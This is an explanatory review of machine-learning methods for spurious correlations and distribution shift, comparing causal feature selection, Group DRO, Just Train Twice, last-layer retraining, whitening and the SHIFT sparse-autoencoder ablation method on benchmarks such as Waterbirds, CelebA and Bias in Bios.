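An invariance method could fail because its penalty doesn't find the stable features, even if a predictor built on those features would do well. Researchers can check this with tables of named variables, where they can choose the causes themselves. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Earlier benchmarks had defined the environments for each dataset.

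They sorted the variables using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a variable as causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. A larger "arguably causal" set also included variables that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may influence them too. Where they could, they also marked anti-causal variables, which are effects of the outcome. In the diabetes task, where the environments were racial groups, the causal variables were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change them too. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

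Nastl and Hardt then trained 42,000 models, covering many model types for each set of variables, and tuned them using only data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the models with all available variables had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, both inside and outside the training environments. The arguably causal set came next and the strictly causal set last. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy in new environments, and in seven tasks the models with all variables lost significantly less.

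The strictly causal sets were a weak comparison. In the hospital mortality task, for example, the set had only 5 of 7,491 variables, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison, and in 15 tasks models trained on them lost about as much accuracy in the new environment as models trained on the full sets. So the evidence against causal selection is mainly that it discards useful information, and it did not make accuracy more stable.

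Other results from the same study point the same way:

- Five tasks had anti-causal variables. Used alone, these did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, but adding them to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new environment every time.
- Eight tasks had enough training environments for invariant risk minimization, risk extrapolation and similar methods. None of these methods improved on an ordinary model with the arguably causal variables.
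- Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, named any causes at all in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it.
- The researchers also tried 500 random subsets of variables for each task. Subsets significantly outperformed the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of those subsets lacked the variable for the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause.

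Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the variables chosen as causes were often not stable. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each variable's relation to the outcome changed between environments, in the three tasks where causal models did worst by comparison. The relation changed most for several variables labelled causal, including race and place of birth as predictors of income, and hardly changed for many non-causal variables. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured factors were disturbing the relations, and in both cases the theory does not guarantee that these predictors will stay reliable in a new environment.

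To show when causal selection does help, they generated artificial data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal variable, r stands for the non-causal ones, a and b are fixed, and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the test data as well, a model with all variables did better. With s = −1, a model that used only x did better. The size of the shift at which the ranking changes follows from the formula. Suppose that x and r are independent and that b·r and the noise both have variance 1. A model with all variables then has an expected squared error of 1 + (s − 1)², and a model with x alone has 1 + s².

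| Strength s after the shift | Error with all variables | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (no relation) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Discarding r helps only if its relation to the outcome falls below half its strength in training, so a cue can be worth keeping even if its strength varies.

The reply explains Nastl and Hardt's result more than it refutes it. They had already written that their findings contradict the idea that the theory's assumptions hold in such data, not the theory itself. If researchers who consult the medical literature cannot identify the stable variables, a developer who wants to rely on causes has the same problem.

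*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argues that hidden confounders, unmeasured factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome, explain why ordinary training and large sets of variables do so well. If a hidden confounder differs between environments, there may be no stable relation among the measured variables. In one artificial example, the outcome rises with the input inside every environment, but environments with higher inputs have lower outcomes overall. Ordinary regression on the pooled data, invariant risk minimization, risk extrapolation and Group DRO all learned that the outcome falls as the input rises. Giving the model summaries of each environment, such as the mean of its inputs, restored the right direction. Adding a variable that carried information about the hidden confounder helped more, even though that variable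 did not cause the outcome.

Invariance training would discard this kind of information. However, using every variable was not best for every method when Reddy and colleagues compared five training methods on Nastl and Hardt's three kinds of variable set. In new environments, boosted decision trees scored 69.9% with causal variables, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all variables. An ordinary neural network scored 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Invariant risk minimization scored between 61% and 65% with each of the three sets. For the trees and the ordinary network, the large gain came from adding variables whose causal role was doubtful, and adding the clearly non-causal ones changed the score by half a point or less.

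### Benchmarks that do not reverse the shortcut

Defenders of invariance object that most of these tests could not have favoured it. If a shortcut does harm after a shift, models that exploit it more should do better in-distribution and worse out-of-distribution. But on many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern disappears when a shift exposes reliance on spurious features. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they examined, which came from DomainBed and a second collection, WILDS.

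Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo had stated earlier, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), that a test is useful only if the spurious correlation reverses after the shift or becomes much noisier. That agrees with the calculation above, where a correlation that only weakened still helped. *Spawrious* (2023) had made a similar complaint about existing benchmarks, noting for example that in one set of satellite images the test pictures come from later years but the correlations in the training data don't reverse.

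The objection is right about what DomainBed can show, but it doesn't show that invariance methods win when the correlation reverses. DomainBed's coloured digits do contain a reversal, and the methods' advantage there depended on oracle selection. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* uses another version of the coloured digits and reports out-of-distribution accuracies of 72% for invariant risk minimization and 69% for ordinary training with 500 examples. With 2,000 examples, the accuracies were 91% and 90%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes experiments that added artificial shortcuts to medical data. Methods for generalizing across environments significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the shortcut was extremely strong and flipped in the test data. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data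 without the shortcut.

Harmful reversals may also be present in standard benchmarks without affecting the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and found them, sometimes with more than half of the test examples. These subsets were coherent in content rather than random collections of hard pictures, although a search for bad subsets will tend to find some. DomainBed's averages, and those of Nastl and Hardt, would not reveal a failure confined to such a subset.

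### The price of removing a feature

Ablating a feature inside a network, as some mechanism-level methods do, carries the same risk as deleting a column from a table. Someone applying Marks and colleagues' SHIFT method to a diabetes model might remove a latent for high blood pressure, on the grounds that high blood pressure is a consequence of diabetes and not a cause. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that this would make the model less accurate in a new population. They deleted variables before training, so their models could adapt to their absence. A network that loses a feature after training can't adapt unless someone retrains it, so its accuracy could fall further.

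Whether a feature is causal and whether it is stable are separate questions. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a correlation due to a common cause can be highly stable if the links from that cause to the feature and to the label are both natural phenomena, as with biological markers of a disease. Examining a network's internals can show what a feature represents and how strongly the output depends on it, but not whether the feature's relation to the label will hold at a new hospital, because that depends on the hospital. To decide whether to ablate a feature, a developer needs data from several environments or knowledge of where the model will be used, and either could also inform a behavioural method.

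Removing a stable feature is easier to justify when the feature is unacceptable for another reason, as with the hospital stamp, or when it helps most people but fails for a small group. Lower average accuracy may be worth accepting in those cases.

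## Rebalancing the data instead of opening the network

Deleting a feature lowers accuracy when the feature carries useful information. Rebalancing leaves every feature in place but makes the shortcut less useful during training. The best argument that rebalancing is enough, without looking inside the network, is that networks often learn the core feature anyway.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds had their usual background. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

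| Birds on their usual background in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With no background to interfere, even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land recognized birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. On this view, training on examples in which the bird and background don't match is enough to make the network use what it has already learned.

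### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss on the training examples in group g. Computing every group's loss before each adjustment would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running weight q_g for each group. These weights add up to 1, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

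1. Draw a group at random, and then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 0.25 each, the loss is 3 for waterbirds on land and 0.5 for the other groups, and η is 0.1. After one update for each group, the weight of waterbirds on land is 0.30. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.80 after ten updates for each group. In practice, the group's loss falls as training emphasizes it, and its weight then stops growing.

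Group DRO does little for a large network trained in the usual way. Once the network fits every training example, the worst group's training loss is close to zero, just like the average. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from other hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. With standard settings, ordinary training and Group DRO both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

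The remedy is strong regularization, which stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either ended training early or raised the penalty on large weights to 1,000 or 10,000 times its usual value. The network then misclassifies some training examples, and the training objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training produced a network that correctly classified only 35.7% of the rare group's training pictures and 21.3% of the worst group's test pictures. With group DRO, accuracy on the worst group was 97.5% in training and 84.6% in testing.

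Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and test. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tunable constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight worked nearly as well as Group DRO on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4% for the best Group DRO model. On MNLI, where words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training and the 77.7% of Group DRO. A fixed weight can overemphasize a rare group at the expense of the others, whereas Group DRO adjusts the weights as the losses change.

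### Using a first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* uses a first model's mistakes in place of the group labels that Group DRO needs for its training data, because a network tends to learn the common groups first. The developer has to stop training the first model early, since a fully trained one might make no mistakes on that data.

On Waterbirds, the collected mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. That group made up 19.1% of the mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training set. When the researchers replaced each mistake with a random picture from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed (from 86.7% to 86.0%). The method therefore works because the mistakes improve the balance between groups, and the specific pictures matter little.

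The researchers chose the length of the first training run and the extra weight that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The labelled set can be small, though, since 119 pictures were enough for Waterbirds.

### Refitting only the last layer

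Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting. After ordinary training, the developer runs a small balanced set of new pictures through the network and records the activations that enter the last layer. The developer then fits a logistic regression to those activations and replaces the last layer with it. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues used about 500 pictures, with 2,048 activation values per picture. Because they had so few pictures, they added a penalty that sets many of the regression's weights to zero, and averaged ten fits to different balanced subsets.

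The starting network can be very poor. One network with a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% on Waterbirds reached 88.0% after the refit.

Rebalancing works better when the balanced pictures are new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on CelebA when they drew the balanced set from the training data, and 89.0% when they first kept all the blond men out of the data used to train the features. This is probably because the network had memorized the blond men it was trained on, so their activations did not predict those of new blond men well. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) applies the same principle by training the features and the last layer on separate parts of the training data.

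On Waterbirds, little of the success comes from the network having learned the core feature from biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all of it on the balanced pictures alone, without the 4,795 biased ones. It reached 89.3%, compared with 92.9% for their own method. Without ImageNet pretraining, their method reached only 53.9%, so the network could recognize birds mainly because of its pretraining. CelebA is better evidence that networks learn the core feature from biased data, since the method reached 85.0% there without any pretraining, using a training set 34 times as large as that of Waterbirds.

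### Scores with and without group labels

The original results for all three methods come from old networks, and each depended on group labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. In their hardest setting, not even the validation data had group labels, so methods that need groups treated each class as a group. The table compares their worst-group accuracies in that setting with the original ones, and includes Kirichenko and colleagues' figures for ordinary training.

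| Method | Group labels in the original work | Waterbirds, original | CelebA, original | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | All training and validation examples | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.1% | 68.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation examples, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 71.2% | 48.3% |
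| Last-layer retraining | Validation examples, for fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 73.7% |

Group DRO and Just Train Twice lose most of their advantage without the labels, although the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. On CelebA, sampling blond and non-blond pictures equally often reached 74.1%, which is as good as any of the three, and it requires no knowledge of gender.

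Last-layer retraining seems to be an exception on Waterbirds, but the validation set probably supplied the same information in another form. The smallest group makes up about a tenth of the standard validation set but only about a hundredth of the training set, so refitting the last layer on validation pictures uses many birds on unusual backgrounds, even if nobody has labelled them. Somebody had to know about the shortcut to assemble such a validation set. A similar method that balances the classes and refits the last layer on the training data reached only 76.3%.

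Yang and colleagues found a partial substitute for group labels in tuning. When they used worst-class accuracy to decide when to stop training, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than with the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points lower when they used overall accuracy. They also warn against optimizing only for worst-group accuracy, because models that scored higher on it tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of some class were wrong.

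Their benchmark also shows which failures a better last layer can fix. They rebalanced the data for either the last layer or the layers below it and measured the change in worst-group accuracy:

| Problem in the training data | Rebalancing the last layer | Rebalancing the layers below |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious feature predicts the label | +8.1 points | −0.3 points |
| One class is rare | +11.9 points | −0.2 points |
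| Some attribute, such as a background, is rare | 0.0 points | +1.1 points |
| Some attribute is missing altogether | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

The claim that ordinary training already produces good enough features holds for the first two problems. It doesn't extend to every kind of shift.

### When the rare groups are empty

All three methods reweight existing examples, so they fail if none of those examples break the spurious correlation. Suppose the training set consists of 500 waterbirds on water and 500 landbirds on land, and the validation set has the same two groups. A rule that uses only the background then makes no mistakes in either group.

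- Group DRO takes the maximum over the groups that have examples. That maximum is zero for the background rule and for the bird rule alike, whatever weights the algorithm assigns.
- Just Train Twice may collect some mistakes, but every one of them is a bird on its usual background. Counting them more often leaves the background as a perfect predictor.
- Last-layer retraining has no balanced set to use. A set with equal numbers of the two available groups contains the same perfect correlation, so the refitted layer can rely on the background again.

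The validation set doesn't help either, since the background rule scores perfectly on it. A few rare examples are better than none, but Delzer and Bender found that tuning becomes unreliable when the validation set contains very few.

Last-layer retraining has an advantage if the rare examples become available only after the network has been trained. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the features on Waterbirds without either rare group and then refitted the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 89.9%. But refitting the last layer on balanced data cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. In another experiment, each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck, and the task was to name the vehicle. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training pictures, a refitted last layer could identify the vehicles with high accuracy. When it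 matched in all of them, the result was about the same as for a network trained on the digits alone, which scored 61.4%. The network had learned little about vehicles because the digit was much easier to learn and always matched the vehicle.

### Whitening as a substitute for labels

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, replace group labels with an assumption about which features are likely to be spurious. A probe or last layer usually pays a penalty for large weights, and this favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. If v_k is the influence of direction k on the output and λ_k is the variance of the activations in that direction, the penalty is proportional to

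Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

If activations have a variance of 25 along a background direction and 1 along a bird direction, the background can influence the output as much as the bird does for a twenty-fifth of the penalty. Whitening rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, which makes the penalty for equal influence the same in every direction.

Whitening the activations before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without any group labels. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MNLI, where the spurious feature is negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that these words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a model may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The method works only when the spurious features are the high-variance ones, and it does not check whether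 they are.

Whitening also improved last-layer retraining on balanced data, but only on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues' Waterbirds validation set had 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset could contain at most 52 pictures, about a tenth as many as Kirichenko and colleagues used. The two papers' scores are therefore not comparable, and whitening might help less where balanced data are plentiful.

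### What last-layer retraining owes to interpretability

Last-layer retraining counts as a behavioural method, but it depends on the core feature being readable from the activations. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that, on Waterbirds, the network's output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The network processed the two almost independently and combined them at the end, so changing the last layer's weights can be enough to make it rely more on the bird.

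The regression finds the weights from the labelled examples, so nobody has to know which of the 2,048 values respond to water. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes mapping where in a picture a single neuron responds, but the retraining does not use those maps.

Refitting the last layer can't repair what happens in earlier layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. It improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the classifier to features from all layers. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit in an ImageNet network that tends to classify objects by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its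 last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

Last-layer retraining is the most important comparison for a mechanism-level method. If researchers use 500 group-labelled pictures to locate a shortcut and ablate it, they should also report how well the network performs when they refit its last layer to the same pictures, because refitting takes minutes and requires no interpretation. Interpretation has more to offer when a person who saw the shortcut inside the network would recognize it as irrelevant, but nobody has examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree.

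## Editing the internal features of a text classifier

Looking inside a network has the strongest case for being useful when the shortcut and the label agree in every available example, since rebalancing requires examples where they disagree. Marks (2024) makes this argument in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*. Two classifiers might read biographies to tell nurses from professors, with a training set in which all the nurses are women and all the professors are men. One classifier relies on the work the biography describes, and the other relies on gender.

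1. The two classifiers give the same output for every biography in the training set.
2. Losses and accuracies on that set depend only on the outputs and the labels, so they are the same for both classifiers.
3. The classifiers disagree about male nurses and female professors, so it matters which of them a developer has.
4. They may compute their shared outputs in different ways, and their activations on the training biographies may show this.
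5. A person who understands those activations can tell which classifier works as intended.

The reasoning about outputs holds for a training set of any size. Real classifiers seldom agree exactly, but Marks uses exact agreement as a simplified stand-in for cases where people cannot judge which of two different outputs is better.

The claims about the internals are less certain. The classifiers must differ somewhere in their weights, but the difference could be in a part of the network that is inactive on all the training biographies. Even if the difference is visible, someone still has to judge that gender is irrelevant to the task. Inspecting the internals is therefore a way to apply human judgement when there are no informative examples to label. Marks and colleagues consider that judgement the right basis for a remedy, because a shortcut is a signal that nobody intended the classifier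 to use, however well it predicts the label.

The argument also assumes that nobody can obtain labelled examples in which the cues conflict, which is artificial for biographies. A single biography of a male nurse would distinguish the two classifiers, and Matton and colleagues' method of swapping names and pronouns could produce thousands of similar tests. Marks distinguishes a strict version of the problem, in which the developer has only the biased biographies, from a relaxed one that adds unlabelled biographies from the other groups. A reader of his essay suggested a behavioural method called DivDis, which trains several classifiers on one network so that they rely on independent information, then uses validation data to pick the best one. But picking the best one requires labels, which even the relaxed version rules out.

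### How SHIFT works

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) is meant for the strict version. It starts from a language model, sparse autoencoders for the model's various components, and a linear classifier trained on the model's activations for the biased data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the latents that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. Marks and colleagues call these a circuit.
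2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones by setting them to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data, using activations from the edited model.

In the first step, the importance of latent i on an input x is the change in the classifier's loss m when the latent's activation fᵢ is set to zero:

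effectᵢ = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x)

Running the model again for each of many thousands of latents would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from the slope of the loss:

effectᵢ ≈ −fᵢ(x) · ∂m/∂fᵢ

If a latent has an activation of 2 and the slope is −0.3, for example, ablating it should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it. The slope can change as the activation falls to zero, so they evaluated it at ten points along the way. They then added up each latent's effects over the words of a biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the latents above a threshold that Marks describes as arbitrary.

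The researchers judged each latent by the passages that activated it most strongly in the Pile, a large collection of general text, and by the words whose probability it changed most. Some latents responded only to female pronouns, while others promoted words associated with women in women's biographies.

One objection is that this step brings in the missing information. The Pile presumably contains text about male nurses and female professors, and people's labels for the latents may depend on those examples. Marks replied that the biased biographies would have been enough to label the latents, because a latent for female pronouns would be recognizable there too. Strictly, those biographies could not rule out that the latent responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he found that hypothesis far-fetched. He conceded that such alternatives may be harder to dismiss with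 larger models and subtler behaviour.

This reply is a prediction, since the researchers did use the Pile. It also overlooks the language model's earlier training on general text. The model may represent gender separately from profession only because the two vary independently in that text. SHIFT needs no additional labels, but it depends on a model that has seen more varied data. Kirichenko and colleagues' results without ImageNet pretraining showed that last-layer retraining has a similar dependence.

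### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained classifiers only on male professors and female nurses, then tested them on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifiers used activations from two language models, the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit.

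They compared SHIFT with several alternatives:

- Random ablation removes the same number of latents, chosen at random.
- Concept bottleneck probing gives the classifier only a list of scores for how closely the model's activations match various concepts.
- Label-guided ablation removes the same number of latents or neurons, choosing those that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced data.
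- Balanced training fits the linear classifier to labelled data from all four groups.

In the table, "gender" is the share of predictions that match the person's gender (counting "nurse" as female), so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
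| Random ablation | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Label-guided ablation of neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Label-guided ablation of latents | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
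| Balanced training | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

Each classifier's accuracy on the groups it never saw in training can be calculated from its profession and gender figures. A correct prediction of profession also matches gender for male professors and female nurses, the groups seen in training, but not for female professors and male nurses. If P and G are the profession and gender percentages, average accuracy is therefore P + G − 50 on the seen groups and P − G + 50 on the unseen ones. With ordinary training, the Pythia classifier was 99.3% accurate on the seen groups and 24.5% accurate on the unseen ones. SHIFT with retraining lowered the first figure slightly, to 95.1%, and raised the second to 91.1%.

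Ablating random latents had no effect, so the choice of latents matters. Latents chosen by human judgement worked at least as well as those chosen using the balanced labels on Pythia, but somewhat less well on Gemma. Ablating neurons worked poorly even when they were chosen using the labels, because the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession. The researchers gave up on applying SHIFT itself to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

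Retraining on the biased data could have undone the edit. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in that data, so training would have pushed the classifier to use any gender information it could recover from the remaining activations. The retrained classifier did not use gender, which shows that the ablation had removed enough, though how cleanly a feature can be removed in general depends on the geometry of the activations. On Gemma, ablation alone also damaged the core feature, and retraining was needed to repair it.

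The balanced classifier is close to what last-layer retraining would produce with labels for all four groups. Without those labels, SHIFT with retraining came within three points of the balanced classifier's worst-group accuracy on Pythia and nearly equalled it on Gemma. The advantage of SHIFT with retraining over other methods that need no balanced data is less clear. On Gemma, concept bottleneck probing came within about five points of it on profession accuracy and six on worst-group accuracy.

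The researchers who judged the latents had also chosen gender as the shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that people can pick out gender latents when they know that gender is the problem, but not that they would have found them without knowing this.

### Deleting the gendered words

Someone who knows that gender is the problem has a much simpler option. Critics of the experiment deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biased biographies, then trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M's first-layer activations for the remaining text. On the balanced data, the probe had an accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

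The critics then tried a different model and used only its embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each word before processing the text further. After they deleted the gendered words, a probe trained on the biased data was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data. A probe trained on unbiased data scored 89%. The difference comes from a single training run and may be chance, but the results suggest that this task hardly requires a language model or an understanding of how one works.

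One drawback of word deletion in this comparison is that its result depends on the layer. It reached only 86.5% at the fourth layer of Pythia, which the SHIFT experiment used. A developer would therefore need a way to choose the layer, and the biased data may give little guidance.

Ablating latents in different places shows why such a simple method can compete. The embedding of a word does not depend on its context, so an embedding latent can only detect particular words. When the critics ablated only the 10 relevant embedding latents, accuracy was 85.6% and worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55 latents. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's effect in this experiment was therefore equivalent to deleting words.

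*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern. In its version of the Pythia experiment, ablating latents only at the embedding raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 86%, and ablating them everywhere raised it to 88%. But ablating latents from one newer type of autoencoder at the fourth layer raised it to 90%, so the method does not depend on access to the embedding. Latents at a later layer can combine information from several words, although for this task they may encode little more than which pronouns appeared.

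Marks accepted the main criticism that a simple method with the same information can match SHIFT on this task. He distinguished whether a method works as intended from whether it beats simpler ones, and thought people often underrate the second question. The classifier did not relearn gender after the ablation, which answered the first. He also worried that SHIFT might have worked here only because it was essentially equivalent to deleting words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails. He considered the results without embedding latents very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

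His remaining defence is that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas a person must already know about a correlation to delete the words that carry it. This is a real advantage, but only for detection. Once someone has seen latents for female pronouns in a classifier of professions, they can delete the pronouns from the text instead of editing the network. A simpler check might also have found this shortcut, since a classifier trained on word counts would probably give large weights to "he" and "she". The defence is strongest for shortcuts that do not correspond to a short list of words.

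### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

Later work automated SHIFT, mainly to find out which sparse autoencoders separate concepts best. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed the model the five passages that activated a latent most and the five words that the latent promoted most, and had it rate how closely the latent was related to each concept. They refined its instructions using 60 hand-rated examples. Afterwards, its agreement with their ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is only moderate, even though many of the latents respond to obvious words.

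They also tried a faster procedure with no judge. It trains a second probe to predict the shortcut itself and gives each latent the score

I = (d · P) × (a₁ − a₀)

Here d is the latent's direction in activation space, P is the probe's weight vector, and a₁ and a₀ are the latent's average activations on examples with and without the concept. A latent scores highly if it strongly affects the probe's output and is, on average, much more active on one kind of example than the other. Benchmark results with and without filtering the latents through the language model were highly correlated (0.81), so the researchers considered the faster procedure, which skips the filtering, a good substitute.

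Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adopted the faster procedure in a benchmark of over 200 sparse autoencoders. Their spurious-correlation test reports the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on the intended concept − accuracy before)

For example, Marks and colleagues' Pythia result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

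This version requires data that SHIFT was designed to do without. In the biased data, the gender and profession labels are identical, so a probe can single out gender only if it is trained on data in which they differ. Anyone who has such data, along with the profession labels, could refit the last layer on balanced groups, which is roughly how the benchmark obtains the accuracy that counts as a score of 1. The test can rank autoencoders by how well they isolate a concept, as intended, but it cannot show that ablation beats a behavioural method given the same labels.

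The ranking does bear on whether SHIFT would be practical. In the main results, the researchers ablated 20 latents, about as many as a person could reasonably inspect. With most types of autoencoder, the score on Gemma-2-2B fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000. The researchers suspect that a larger dictionary splits one concept among many narrower latents, so ablating a fixed number leaves more of the concept behind. However, the pattern persisted for most types when they changed the number ablated. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was an exception. It generally improved with size and had the best scores on this test, though it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some others. Its advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

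*SAEBench* includes a harder task than telling professors from nurses. Four of its eight tests use pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut. The other four use Amazon reviews, where the task is to tell two kinds of product apart, such as books and CDs, and the shortcut is whether the review is favourable. Deleting a short list of words is unlikely to remove this shortcut, because reviewers can express approval in many ways. Marks suggested comparing SHIFT with word deletion on the review task, but the benchmark does not do so. Its main baseline instead applies principal component analysis, which describes activations by their directions of greatest variation.

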